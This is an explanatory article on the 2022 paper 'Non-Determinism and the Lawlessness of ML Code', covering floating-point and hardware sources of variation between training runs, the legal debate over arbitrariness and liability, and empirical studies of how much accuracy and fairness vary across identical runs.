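# Christopher De Sa on non-determinism and the "lawlessness" of machine learning code

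## The 2022 paper and the ideas it relies on

In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of ML Code* (2022), the computer scientists A. Feder Cooper, Jonathan Frankle and Christopher De Sa argued that training the same machine learning system twice can give different models, and that legal scholars miss this when they judge a system by the decisions and error rates of a single model. They said the law should account for the range of models and decisions a training process could produce. They concluded that machine learning code does not fit the older cyberlaw idea that "code is law", which assumes that code behaves the same way every time it runs.

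In machine learning, a program derives a decision rule from examples instead of a programmer writing the rule. A lender, for example, might supply records of past borrowers and get a model that scores new applicants. Lenders, employers and courts can use such scores to make decisions about people, so lawyers have reason to care how models produce them.

### Authors and publication

Cooper posted a first version in June 2022, and the finished paper appeared at the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law, held on 1 and 2 November. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, had just turned the symposium into a series after a first meeting in 2019. The organisers wanted papers that integrate computer science and law and do more than apply one to the other (ACM, 2022).

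The paper did well by that standard. Feigenbaum and Weitzner picked it as one of ten illustrative papers in *SoK* (2025), a survey of what the field should cover. But Weitzner had been general chair of the 2022 symposium, and Cooper thanks Feigenbaum for long championing his career in his doctoral dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024). Their choice is good evidence of the paper's standing within a small community, but weaker evidence that outsiders accept its argument.

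Cooper was a doctoral student at Cornell when the paper came out and is now an assistant professor at Yale, according to Harvard's *feder cooper* page. De Sa, who teaches computer science at Cornell, chaired Cooper's doctoral committee. AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* lists De Sa's speciality as high-performance machine learning, in particular "relaxed-consistency" methods. These include letting several processors adjust the same model without waiting for one another, and doing the arithmetic with fewer digits. Both methods accept small irregularities to gain speed, and such irregularities are important in the 2022 paper.

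Frankle had a background in technology policy. According to the speakers' page of AMLD, a machine learning conference, he was the first staff technologist at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, where he contributed to a report on police face recognition and helped develop a programming course for lawyers. The paper's claims belong to all three authors.

De Sa and Cooper had already worked together on a related problem, the search for good hyperparameters. These are settings chosen before training starts, such as how large a correction the program makes at each step. In one experiment that Cooper describes, the researchers trained the same image-recognition network with three different algorithms. One of them, Adam, did worse than the other two when the researchers searched one range of its settings, but just as well when they searched a different range. Someone who saw only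 one set of results would have drawn a conclusion that the other set contradicts. Cooper calls the uncertainty in such cases "non-stochastic", a term the 2022 paper relies on heavily. De Sa also co-wrote a paper on model selection, about how choosing one trained model from several candidates affects fairness, and a later study of how often models from the same training process agree about the same person.

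### How training works and where chance enters

Most of the experiments on this subject use neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. At the start of training, the program gives every weight a starting value. It then takes a small batch of examples, computes the model's answers, and measures how far they are from the right ones. For each weight, it works out which direction of change would reduce the error and moves the weight a little that way, then repeats the process with the next batch. After many passes through the data, the developer stops training and keeps the final weights as the model.

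A training run is one execution of this procedure, and it produces one model. The training process is everything that goes into the run: the code, data, settings, software and hardware.

Developers put chance into this procedure on purpose. They often draw the training examples at random from a larger pool, so two runs may learn from different people's records. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, list four further places where chance enters:

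- The starting weights are random. If they were all alike, similar parts of the network would learn the same thing.
- The program shuffles the order of the batches on each pass, which keeps the model from fitting itself too quickly to one kind of example.
- Some networks contain "dropout" layers, which set random parts of the data passing through them to zero during training.
- The program may alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping a picture, to add variety.

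Each of these tends to make the finished model better, but can also change which model comes out. Many combinations of weights usually fit the training data about equally well, and the one a run ends on depends on its starting weights and the order of the training examples.

Computers normally make these random choices with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes a long sequence of numbers that look random. The sequence depends entirely on the generator's starting number, called the random seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so the training program picks the same starting weights and batch order. A developer who wants to repeat a run therefore fixes the seed. Pham and colleagues use the term "fixed-seed identical training runs" for runs that share a seed, data and settings. Here the term also requires the same software and hardware.

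### Why runs differ even with the seed fixed

Such runs often produce different models, partly because of how computers add numbers.

A computer stores a number with a limited count of digits and rounds off the rest. In the common "double precision" format it has 53 binary digits to work with. That is enough to represent every whole number up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, but just above that point it can represent only the even ones. Take the sum of 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1. The result depends on which two numbers the computer adds first:

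(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶) = 0

In the second line, the exact value of the bracket is −9,999,999,999,999,999. The format can't represent odd numbers this large, so the computer rounds the value to −10¹⁶ and the 1 is lost. This way of storing numbers is called floating point. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

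The example is extreme, and in training the discrepancy usually appears in the last digits of a number. But training involves an enormous number of additions, and deep learning commonly uses a shorter 32-bit format, which rounds more coarsely. Each step also starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small difference early on can change the rest of the run.

Parallel execution changes the order of the additions. Graphics processors, which do most training, are fast because they perform many calculations at once. When several of these calculations need to add their results into the same place in memory, the chip performs the additions one at a time, and Pham and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees their order. One run may compute A + B + C and the next B + C + A. The seed doesn't affect this order, because no random number generator is involved.

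Software libraries also introduce variation. For many basic operations, a library has several algorithms available, and by default it may time them when the operation first comes up and then keep using the fastest. When two algorithms are almost equally fast, the choice can differ between runs, and the results can differ too because the algorithms do not all round the same way. Libraries also prepare training data in several parallel workers. If the workers finish in a different order, the examples may reach the model in a different order, even though the seed prescribed the same shuffle. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues found that fixed-seed runs differed enough to change measurements of fairness, and they attributed the differences to floating-point addition and the run-time choice of operations.

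Developers can suppress most of this variation if they accept slower training. They can load the data with a single worker, restrict the library to deterministic algorithms, and perform order-sensitive additions in a fixed order. The most thorough remedy is to run everything one step at a time on a single processor thread, but Pham and colleagues note that many models would then take months or years to train. *Randomness In Neural Network Training* (2021) measures, across different types of hardware, how much variation the tools introduce and how much removing it slows training. Developers largely accept the variation in exchange for speed, which matters for any rule that would require them to eliminate it.

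Many researchers and practitioners, like lawyers, have overlooked the matter. Of the 901 who answered a survey by Pham and colleagues, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware cause any such variation.

### The two definitions

Cooper, Frankle and De Sa build their argument on two definitions. Under Definition 2.1, a process is non-deterministic if "supplying the same inputs can produce different outputs". Under Definition 2.2, a non-deterministic process is also stochastic if its outcomes "can be reasoned about using probability theory". Every stochastic process is therefore non-deterministic, but they hold that some non-deterministic processes are not stochastic.

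Shuffling training data is a clear example of stochasticity. The algorithm's specification defines how the program draws the order, for instance with every order equally likely, so a statistician can reason about what training will produce on average and how widely the results will spread. The specification doesn't cover which of two calculations on a chip will finish first, because that depends on how the software and hardware execute the code. The authors write that one can still try to apply probability to such variation, but with no guarantee that the conclusions will be sound. They call variation that meets Definition 2.1 but not Definition 2.2 "non-stochastic non-determinism."

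The paper's main example is PyTorch, a popular software library for training neural networks. When PyTorch prepares code to run, it selects a way of executing it that saves time, and this selection can vary from one run to the next. According to a footnote, PyTorch has a "deterministic mode" that enforces determinism in software operations where possible, but it slows programs so much that some developers may find it impractical.

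The paper's terminology changed between 2022 and 2024. In the abstract that Cooper posted in June 2022, the authors proposed to view the outputs of machine learning in general as "probability distributions over possible outcomes". That phrase is hard to reconcile with a category that probability supposedly cannot describe, and the later abstract says only "distributions". When Cooper reprinted the paper in 2024, he called even this a poor choice of word for the non-stochastic case, since most readers take a distribution to be a probability distribution. He changed it to "patterns" at Feigenbaum's suggestion. He also described the paper as early work.

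Under Definition 2.1, whether a process is non-deterministic depends on what one counts as an input. An ordinary training program is non-deterministic if the seed is not counted, because the same data and settings can give different models. Counting the seed makes the algorithm on paper deterministic, and any remaining variation comes from its execution. Someone who calls a training process "reproducible" may mean that the seed is recorded, that a second run gives exactly the same weights, or only that repeated runs perform about equally well on average. A process can meet one of these standards and fail another.

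### A random process and a fixed model

"Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code" applies these ideas to the training process. It treats the trained model as deterministic, meaning that once training has fixed the weights, an applicant whose data hasn't changed gets the same score each time.

They illustrate the difference with an invented lender that predicts credit scores. The lender's engineers train many models by running the same code on different subsets of the data. Across these models, each applicant gets a spread of scores, and the spreads for two applicants partly overlap. Some models give the two applicants clearly different scores, while others score them about the same. Once the lender picks one model to use, each applicant has a single score, with no sign that another run might have given a different one.

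Testing a finished model therefore cannot detect the variation the authors have in mind. An applicant who applies twice and gets the same answer learns only that the model is consistent, not how other models from the same process would have answered. The authors' assumption that a finished model always gives the same answer to the same input suits classifiers and scoring models, which are their subject. It suits chatbots less well, since they commonly pick their words partly at random each time they answer.

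### "Code is law"

The phrase "code is law" comes from legal scholarship on the internet in the 1990s. Joel Reidenberg argued that the technical design of networks imposes rules on the people who use them, much as statutes do. Lawrence Lessig made the phrase famous and treated code as a kind of architecture. A website that demands a password keeps people out just as a locked door does, whether or not they know the law of trespass. James Grimmelmann, who later helped to advise Cooper's doctoral work, held that software differs enough from physical architecture to count as a regulator in its own right. The idea is that software regulates people by determining what they can do, and that legislatures and courts can regulate software by pressing the companies that write it to write it differently. Some writers use the similar phrase "code as law" for a separate project, translating statutes into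 code. Grimmelmann's paper at the 2022 symposium, *Programming Languages and Law*, still starts from the premise "If code is law". The early writers had in mind code that followed if/then rules, so that a given condition always led to the same result. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa call machine learning code "lawless" because its training does not work that way.

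## The argument that such code is "lawless", and the rival views

Judges and machine learning models both turn facts about a person into a result. A judge applies a rule to the evidence, and a lender's model takes an applicant's records and returns a yes or a no. Some legal scholars have even imagined using machine learning to write "personalized" law, with rules fitted to each person's situation. Cooper and colleagues think the comparison between law and machine learning fails, partly for the familiar reason that a court has to justify how it got from the facts to the result, and often nobody can do that for a model. The new reason they add is that training involves chance.

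### Two invented examples

In the authors' hypothetical example, a lender has two applicants whose possible scores partly overlap. Suppose one applicant, Ann, could score from 600 to 680 and the other, Ben, from 650 to 730. One model gives both of them 660 and ranks them equally. Another gives Ann 610 and Ben 720, and if the lender requires 650, only Ben gets a loan.

It is hard to say which model is right, because a person has no true credit score to check against, whereas someone can check whether a picture labeled as a cat shows a cat. The authors conclude that nobody can say for certain whether a correct model would separate these two applicants, and that accuracy is therefore hard to define for a whole training process. They overstate the point a little, because a lender can later compare its scores with actual repayments among the borrowers it accepted. But repayment records won't show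 that Ann deserved 660 rather than 610.

In this example the models differ because they learned from different data, and a developer can remove that difference by fixing the random seed. The authors therefore add a case in which two runs use the same code, data and seed, possibly on different computers. In theory the runs should yield the same model, and curves showing the spread of each model's outputs should coincide, but in the authors' chart they only roughly overlap. The authors attribute the gap to non-stochastic non-determinism, such as "hardware random seeds" that software cannot control. That phrase is imprecise, since no seed governs the timing of parallel calculations, but the argument does not depend on it.

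When the curves are this close, the authors accept that either model may be a reasonable choice. Similar curves can still hide differences between individuals. If one model gives Ann 700 and Ben 600 and the other reverses the scores, the curves are identical, but Ann and Ben have good reason to care which model the lender picks. The models may also be less certain about people of a particular race or gender. Real models often differ more than the invented ones. In the fixed-seed study by Qian, Pham and colleagues, one model could meet a legal fairness threshold that another from the same process failed.

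The authors therefore set a standard for the training process itself. They call a process robust if the variation among its possible models is not "the product of happenstance", such as how a particular chip and software library interact. A lender whose process is not robust will struggle to justify using any model from that process, even one that performs well on its own.

De Sa and his coauthors find randomness in the learning algorithm easier to excuse than the variation that hardware and software libraries add. The randomness helps machine learning handle problems too complicated for hand-written rules, which gives developers a good reason to accept it. They consider speed a weaker excuse for the variation from hardware and libraries, which they think better tools could reduce.

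### From variation to "lawlessness"

The authors call their legal argument a "(sort-of) proof by contradiction", in which one assumes the opposite of what one wants to show and derives something false. They assume that "code is law" holds for machine learning code. If it did, they reason, law would also have to be non-deterministic, and the same facts could lead to different results for no reason.

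They admit that this sometimes happens. Judges disagree with one another, and a single judge may decide similar cases differently. But they hold that law is still largely predictable. They rely on the legal scholar Brian Tamanaha, who argues that legal rules contain few real contradictions and that reasoned analysis can deal with the ambiguities. Tamanaha also warns that the unpredictable cases, though few, are often the ones with the greatest impact. Lawyers regard contradictions between legal rules as a failure, and the legal philosopher Lon Fuller counted them among the "miscarriages" of law.

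Legal systems also require officials to give reasons for their decisions and face questions about them, and people who object have some means of recourse. Over time, this accountability removes arbitrary results, though imperfectly. Machine learning engineers, in contrast, add randomness on purpose and accept more of it to save time. The authors conclude that law and machine learning code are fundamentally different, and that the code's unpredictability causes it to "evade regulation".

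Cooper and colleagues took the word "lawless" from the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) used "Code is Lawless" as the heading for a discussion of robots and other systems that may do things nobody foresaw, especially if they keep learning after release. The lender's model differs because it stops changing once training ends. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they use the phrase more broadly than Balkin did.

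For Balkin, lawlessness raised the question of whom to hold responsible when such a system does harm. The candidates include its owner, operator, retailer, designers and programmers. Balkin predicted that people would claim credit for a system's valuable surprises and deny responsibility for its harmful ones. He wrote that the law should aim to counter this opportunism by allocating benefits and responsibilities rationally.

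Cooper and colleagues want lawyers to find ways to bring machine learning "to account for the harms it causes", and they do not offer randomness as an excuse either. They write that people can do more to regulate the deployment of such code, but they don't ask anyone to give it up. They would rule out only its use in designing law itself. They also don't want the distributional view to replace case-by-case analysis. Ann can still complain that the lender's decision was wrong, and evidence about the other models the lender might have used could strengthen her complaint.

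### What is wrong with an arbitrary decision?

Suppose the lender rejects Ann, but another run of the same training process would have accepted her. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision like this does not ordinarily wrong her. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and find it most plausible that a decision is arbitrary if it does not serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when a lender that wants profit uses a tool that is bad at finding people who will repay. Such a decision would wrong Ann only if the lender owed her a duty to pursue its own profits competently, and they see no reason to believe in such a duty. A lender that rejected her because of her race would wrong her, but the wrong would be the racial discrimination.

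They allow exceptions. In criminal justice, people have other rights that make arbitrariness matter. An employer that announces its criteria and then ignores them may also wrong applicants who relied on them.

Creel and Hellman argue that the serious moral problem arises when the same people are shut out of many opportunities. A manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces does limited damage, because the next manager will have some other quirk. But more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same provider of automated candidate screening, and if many employers rely on one algorithm, its mistake about a person can affect her application to each of them. Separate algorithms can have the same effect if their developers train them on similar data. They recommend adding randomness, so a company could keep several models that perform about equally well and pick one by chance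 for each decision. That way, one model's quirk wouldn't exclude the same people every time.

Creel and Hellman had written that an algorithm gives the same result for the same inputs, and that one with some randomness in it is still reproducible "at a higher level of abstraction". Cooper and colleagues reply that the first statement is true of a finished model but not of the process that produced it, and that the second assumes probability theory can describe the randomness. Their point about finished models is sound, but the other criticism only partly applies. Creel and Hellman were referring to the randomness they themselves propose to add, as they say in a parenthesis that Cooper and colleagues leave out when they quote the sentence.

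The reply also does not affect the moral claim. A lender that uses one of several equally good models is serving its own aims, whatever made the models differ. Variation between runs might even help Ann. If ten lenders each train their own model, some may accept her even if others refuse. But if one company trains a single model and sells it to all ten, the chance result of one training run decides all ten applications. If that model rejects her, her exclusion is as broad as Creel and Hellman fear, and it is harder to justify because another run would have accepted her.

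In *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer (2022) consider how one algorithm treats two similar people, not how several models treat one person. In their leading example, police arrest two neighbours, Alex and Barbara, for the same nonviolent crime. Both are unemployed, which earns two points on an Ohio tool for assessing defendants before trial. The tool adds a point for anyone who has moved home in the past six months. Alex moved in seven months ago, so the score stays at two, which means low risk, and Alex goes home. Barbara moved in a month later and stays in custody because her third point makes her medium risk.

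They compare their concern to substantive due process, the American doctrine that lets courts strike down arbitrary government action even when officials have followed fair procedures. They expect machine learning to create more abrupt jumps in outcomes. In one example, a simple model for setting credit card limits records only whether an applicant earns at least $50,000. Someone who earns exactly $50,000 gets a limit of $5,011.50, while someone who earns one dollar less gets a limit of $11.50.

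Even so, Bambauer and colleagues don't want developers to smooth out every jump. They recommend that organisations look for large jumps and investigate them before deciding whether to remove them. For example, most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65, so a lender may have a sound reason to give a poor 64-year-old a much lower score than a 65-year-old. An uninsured illness could ruin the younger borrower.

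Cooper and colleagues object that this account deals only with stochastic effects in a particular model, and that other sources of non-determinism widen the risk. Bambauer and colleagues list five causes of sudden jumps, and variation between training runs is not among them, though one of the five, overfitting, can involve chance patterns in the data. But they don't present the list as complete, and their main concern does not depend on training. The Ohio tool, for example, is a fixed table of points, and Barbara would have the same complaint if a clerk had added them up by hand. Both problems can affect people close to a cutoff, because even a slight change in their scores after retraining can change the decision.

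Neither problem necessarily gives a rejected applicant a legal claim. Bambauer and colleagues explain that the constitutional limits on arbitrary decisions apply only to government, and that American private employers can generally hire on any basis the law does not specifically prohibit. Even an applicant who proved that another training run would have got her the job would usually need to show that the employer had broken a legal rule.

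### Does unpredictable code escape regulation?

Even if machine learning code is nothing like law, institutions may still be able to regulate it. A tiger is unpredictable and nothing like law, yet courts can hold its keeper liable for the harm it does.

Martin Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in *PNAS* in October 2026, argues that existing law can already deal with AI. One of its comparisons is with strict liability for wild animals. Hilbert is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI. His article neither cites nor replies to the 2022 paper, but it bears directly on whether unpredictability defeats regulation. He argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of an AI system: what it should optimise, which data it learns from, where a company deploys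 it and how users instruct it. In his view, courts can trace those choices and divide responsibility accordingly.

To explain where chance fits in, Hilbert uses an analogy with dice. A manufacturer whose die can land on only one face knows the result in advance and intends it. The manufacturer of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but no particular roll. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage. In five rolls, the probability is

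6 × (1/6)⁵ = 1/1,296 ≈ 0.08%

Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is roughly the probability for one number chosen beforehand. The manufacturer chose to sell a die that could produce the bad streak, and could calculate the risk, even though it didn't choose the streak itself. A clear warning might shift responsibility to the user. Without one, the manufacturer may be reckless or negligent, depending on how foreseeable the harm was. On this view, when randomness is designed, the manufacturer is culpable for choosing the distribution rather than for the single result.

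Hilbert applies the analogy to language models. It also works for training if each training run counts as a roll. The lender decided which data to use, how many models to train and which to deploy. Its engineers also made a choice about the variation that nobody designed, because they could have used PyTorch's slower deterministic mode where it works.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a manufacturer can work out the odds from the shape of the die, while Cooper and colleagues deny that probability theory gives reliable answers about variation from hardware and software. But negligence depends on what a party should have known, and a lender can learn a good deal by training its model several times and comparing the decisions. If training is expensive, it may be able to afford only a few runs.

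Proving fault may be harder. Hilbert concedes that victims often won't be able to show which design decision inside an opaque model caused their injury. The proposed solution is for courts to presume a defect when a foreseeable kind of harm occurs, and to let the company try to show that it took adequate care. As an example of how American institutions already compensate people when causes are uncertain, Hilbert cites the national fund for vaccine injuries, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, without an official finding that a vaccine caused the injury.

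The proof by contradiction also relies on too strong a reading of "code is law". Lessig claimed that software constrains people in something like the way law does, which doesn't require software to have law's other qualities. If answerability were the test, ordinary deterministic code would fail too, since a password screen gives no reasons and can't be cross-examined. Predictability is a better basis for contrasting machine learning code with ordinary code, but by the paper's own account a finished model treats the same applicant the same way every time, so it constrains people as consistently as any if/then rule.

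Law doesn't always consist of precise rules. A standard such as "reasonable care" leaves much of the outcome to a judgment about the particular case. In a footnote, Cooper and colleagues suggest that non-deterministic code may resemble standards more than rules, but they set the idea aside as outside the scope of a short paper. If so, law and machine learning code differ less than their argument requires.

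Their claim is stronger if "evade regulation" means something more limited. Part of the "code is law" idea was that governments could shape what people do by controlling how companies write software. In machine learning, the training code does not determine which rule applicants will face. A regulator could read and approve every line of the lender's code. The lender could then run it twice and get one model that accepts Ann and another that rejects her.

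## How much identical training runs differ, and whether probability can describe it

Cooper and colleagues base their factual case mainly on the fixed-seed study by Qian and colleagues. Qian's team tested 27 techniques for training image-recognition networks, of which 22 were methods for reducing bias and five were ordinary baselines. They made 16 fixed-seed runs of each technique, which gave 432 models, and scored every model on seven measures of bias. The training took 7,117 hours, or almost ten months of computer time.

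The 2022 paper takes a figure of 12.6% from this study, which is the widest gap in overall score between the fairest and the least fair of 16 runs. The technique with this gap labelled photographs of celebrities, and its fairness was measured by demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives men and women a positive label. The fairest run scored 27.3% and the least fair 39.9%, where zero means equal rates, so the gap is in percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.9 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two runs picked at random would differ by about 3.3 points on average.

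Other techniques varied much less. With a standard network that labels objects in everyday scenes, the 16 runs differed by at most 0.1 points on demographic parity. But they differed by up to 2.6 points on disparate impact, a measure based on the ratio between the groups' rates. For at least one type of object, one run showed no bias on that measure and another showed the maximum. Such extreme results probably involve labels that apply to few test images, where a few changed predictions can change the score a lot.

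The comparison with the most obvious legal interest involves a much smaller gap. Qian's team retrained a published network designed to avoid gender bias. One run scored 17.9% on disparate impact and another 20.4%. The study counts a model as fair below 20%, so only the first counts as fair, although the two are close. For every 100 positive labels that go to the favoured group, an equally large disfavoured group would get about 82 from the first model and just under 80 from the second. The 2022 paper refers to "vastly different fairness levels" among models from one process, which may be a fair description of the 12.6-point gap but not of this pair.

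The study used only photographs, and none of its models made decisions about loans or jobs, so it can't show how much a lender's models would differ between runs. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) came closer to lending in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, where they predicted people's income and employment from US census data. Fairness varied widely between those runs too, but they let the random choices change from run to run, so their results are not evidence about fixed-seed runs.

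### Is hardware and software variation a separate kind?

According to the 2022 paper, variation from hardware and software resists statistical analysis, but its main evidence is a statistical analysis of that variation by Qian and colleagues. They treat each set of 16 runs as a sample from a wider distribution and use significance tests to separate real effects from chance.

One of the bias-reducing methods shows why researchers need the tests. In a single run it could seem to work, with a bias score of 6.1% against 7.8% for a run of the baseline. Over all 16 runs, its average was worse than the baseline's, 8.7% against 7.4%. A difference that large would come up only about once in 900 tries if the method had no effect. In 14 of 154 such comparisons, a researcher who trained each model once could have mistaken a harmful method for a helpful one. If probability could not reliably describe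 fixed-seed runs, the gaps would still be observations of these 16 runs, but nobody could use them to say what a seventeenth was likely to do.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network to sort small pictures into ten categories. They allowed only one source of variation at a time, with 100 runs for each. When only the starting weights varied, two models disagreed on an average of 10.7% of the test pictures. When the only source was Nvidia's low-level software library for its graphics chips, they disagreed on 10.5%. With every source active at once, they disagreed on 10.7%.

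Identical training runs differ because training is extremely unstable. In one test, the researchers changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one of the two networks labelled 41% of the test pictures correctly and the other 31%. Both ended at about 90%, but as different models. Over 100 runs with changes this small, pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of the pictures. Almost any disturbance grows until it has about the same effect as choosing all the starting weights at random again.

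*Randomness In Neural Network Training* contains a similar result for a larger network. Models disagreed on 14.89% of predictions when only the algorithm's random choices varied, and on 14.68% when only the hardware and software varied.

Linear models, which add up weighted inputs and have no hidden layers, are an exception. Summers and Dinneen found that the tiny change to a starting weight did not alter any of these models' test predictions, because training has one best solution and always moves towards it. The order in which a chip adds numbers would therefore have little effect on a lender's simple linear scorecard, though different samples of past borrowers would still produce different models.

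Fairness may be more sensitive to some sources of randomness than to others. Ganesh and colleagues trained a small network on the income data 50 times under each of three conditions. Fairness varied as much when they changed only the order of the data as when they changed both the order and the starting weights. It varied much less when they changed only the starting weights. They attribute this to the model's predictions for under-represented groups, which are the least stable, so the most recent batches can easily shift them. They also built data orders that widened or narrowed the fairness gap within a single pass through the data, with little effect on overall accuracy. A developer could therefore deliberately produce a difference in fairness that looks like chance.

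This does not strictly contradict Summers and Dinneen, who used a deeper network and did not measure fairness. But the seed controls data order, so Cooper and colleagues would call the dominant source of variation in this experiment stochastic. The experiment did not include variation from hardware or software.

The two categories can also overlap. *Randomness In Neural Network Training* reports a test that put an entire training set into a single batch, so its order could not matter in exact arithmetic. The test used Google's TPU chips, which are built to execute a program identically each time, and changed only the order of the data. The resulting models still gave different predictions. The seed determined the order, but the order affected the predictions only because computers round numbers.

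Someone who saw only the finished models could hardly tell which source of variation had made them differ, and Cooper and colleagues accept that this is not always clear. They have better support for a narrower claim, that a developer can try as many seeds as needed but can't choose the timing of calculations on a chip, and that the amount of variation depends on the equipment. In the hardware comparison, fixed-seed models diverged more on one Nvidia chip than on the other graphics chips, while on TPUs their accuracy did not vary at all, so sixteen runs on one machine may be a poor guide to how much results will vary on another.

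Statisticians know this problem well. A poll of one town, for example, may be misleading about the next. The problem limits what anyone can infer from a sample, but probability can still describe the variation.

The authors' move from "probability distributions" to "distributions" and then "patterns" fits this narrower claim. They also changed their explanation of the gap between two similar models. In the first version, they attributed it to a stochastic training procedure and didn't mention a seed. In the published version, they fixed the seed and attributed the gap to the hardware. Cooper wrote in his 2024 dissertation that the approach can show "empirically" how much the other sources matter, even if probability is less useful for analysing them in theory.

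On that reading, the dispute is mostly about guarantees. Probability theory can't guarantee in advance how a chip will behave, but researchers can measure its behavior through repeated runs. The dissertation also repeats the claim that such variation resists statistical analysis, which is more than the experiments support.

### Does it matter which run a developer keeps?

When one training run scores 95% and another 94%, the first model may be no better than the second. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. After the longest training, the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst on 10,000 test pictures. Jordan then split the test pictures into two halves to see whether the runs that did best on one half also did better on the other.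 The top quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

Single pictures still flip from run to run. One test picture got the right label in 36.2% of the longest runs, and another in 60.7%. If the errors are independent, a run should get both right with probability

0.362 × 0.607 ≈ 22.0%

The observed figure was 21.8%. Each run in effect tosses a separate weighted coin for every doubtful picture, and the chance differences average out over thousands of pictures. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation in accuracy between runs would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new pictures, compared with 0.149 points on the test set.

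If a lender's models behave this way, the lender loses little accuracy by keeping whichever run it chooses. But it also has no reason based on accuracy to prefer a model that rejects Ann, the applicant in the earlier example, to an equally accurate one that accepts her.

The number of people in Ann's position can be large even when accuracy is stable. Suppose that a share *q* of runs predict that an applicant will repay. Suppose also that the training process is calibrated, meaning that among all applicants with the same *q*, the share who really do repay is *q* as well. A single run can be wrong in two ways: it predicts repayment and the applicant defaults, or it predicts default and the applicant repays. The probability of an error is

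*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Two runs disagree when one predicts repayment and the other default, and the probability of that is also 2*q*(1 − *q*). So if a calibrated process is wrong on 10% of applicants, two models from it will disagree on 10% of them on average. Jordan credits this result to Jiang and colleagues, who proved it in 2021. It holds only approximately in practice. The 14-layer network of Summers and Dinneen was wrong on 10.0% of the pictures, and pairs of models disagreed on 10.7%. On a larger and harder collection of photographs, their models were wrong on 28.1% and disagreed on 20.7%.

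Jordan's reassuring result about accuracy does not hold when training is unstable. Jordan adapted two sizes of the language model BERT, 1,000 times each, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation in accuracy on new data was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, so some of the larger model's runs really were better than others.

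The result also doesn't hold when new data differ from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. With the larger deviation, one would expect any 50 runs to include two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. Jordan doesn't know why accuracy varies more on the sketches. This exception matters to lenders because their applicants change when the economy changes or when the lender enters a new market.

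Jordan measured accuracy but not fairness. Fairness scores compare groups, and chance differences between runs average out less in a small group. In *Randomness In Neural Network Training*, the accuracy of networks that labelled celebrity photographs varied up to 3.3 times as much for older people as it did overall. The rate at which the networks missed positive cases varied up to 4.6 times as much for men as for everyone. Men with the positive label made up only 0.8% of the training pictures.

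Part of the 12.6-point gap may likewise be luck in the choice of test pictures, and a larger test set would shrink that part. The significance tests of Qian and colleagues compare techniques and do not separate this luck from lasting differences between models.

A good average can also hide an occasional very bad run. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (October 2026), Coakley and Gundersen reported 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 runs. Some of the networks classified images and others forecast a quantity from its past values. The results often did not follow a bell curve, especially in forecasting, where unusually poor runs were nearly three times as common as in image classification. A developer also could not rely on average performance to find the network whose results varied least, because average performance and consistency were only moderately correlated in forecasting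 and not at all in image classification.

Probability can describe a lopsided distribution as well as a bell curve, and Coakley and Gundersen put this variation in the same class as the uncertainty of a coin toss. But rare failures make small samples unsafe. If one run in 100 goes badly wrong, the chance that a set of 16 runs contains no such failure is

0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85%

Even 100 runs would miss a 1-in-100 outcome 37% of the time. Coakley and Gundersen varied only the seed, partly because Summers and Dinneen had found that all sources of non-determinism have similar effects. Their results therefore can't independently show whether hardware variation has the same long tails.

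Few developers can afford to train a large model 100 times to measure how much its fairness varies between runs. Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring how much it varies across the later passes through the data in a single run instead. In their experiments, a model's fairness changed greatly from one pass to the next, even after its accuracy had settled.

### Can developers remove the variation?

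A developer who fixes the seed and uses deterministic tools can often get the same model twice, but training takes longer. In 2021 Summers and Dinneen reported a slowdown of about 15% for Nvidia's library. *Randomness In Neural Network Training* reported a much wider range across ten common image networks and three graphics chips, with deterministic training taking between 101% and 211% of the normal processing time. In the worst case, a small test network with large filters took 746% of the normal time on Nvidia's P100, the oldest of the three chips, compared with 241% on the V100 and 196% on the T4.

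These figures come from older chips and from training on a single machine, whereas large models are commonly trained across several, so they are a poor guide to the equivalent figures today. Coakley and Gundersen wrote in October 2026 that a fixed seed can make experiments deterministic "with some exceptions".

Making training perfectly repeatable with deterministic tools would not solve Ann's problem. A lender that always uses seed 1 may get the same model and reject her every time, though it might have accepted her with seed 2. Nothing in her application favours one seed over the other, so the lender's decision still depends on an arbitrary number.

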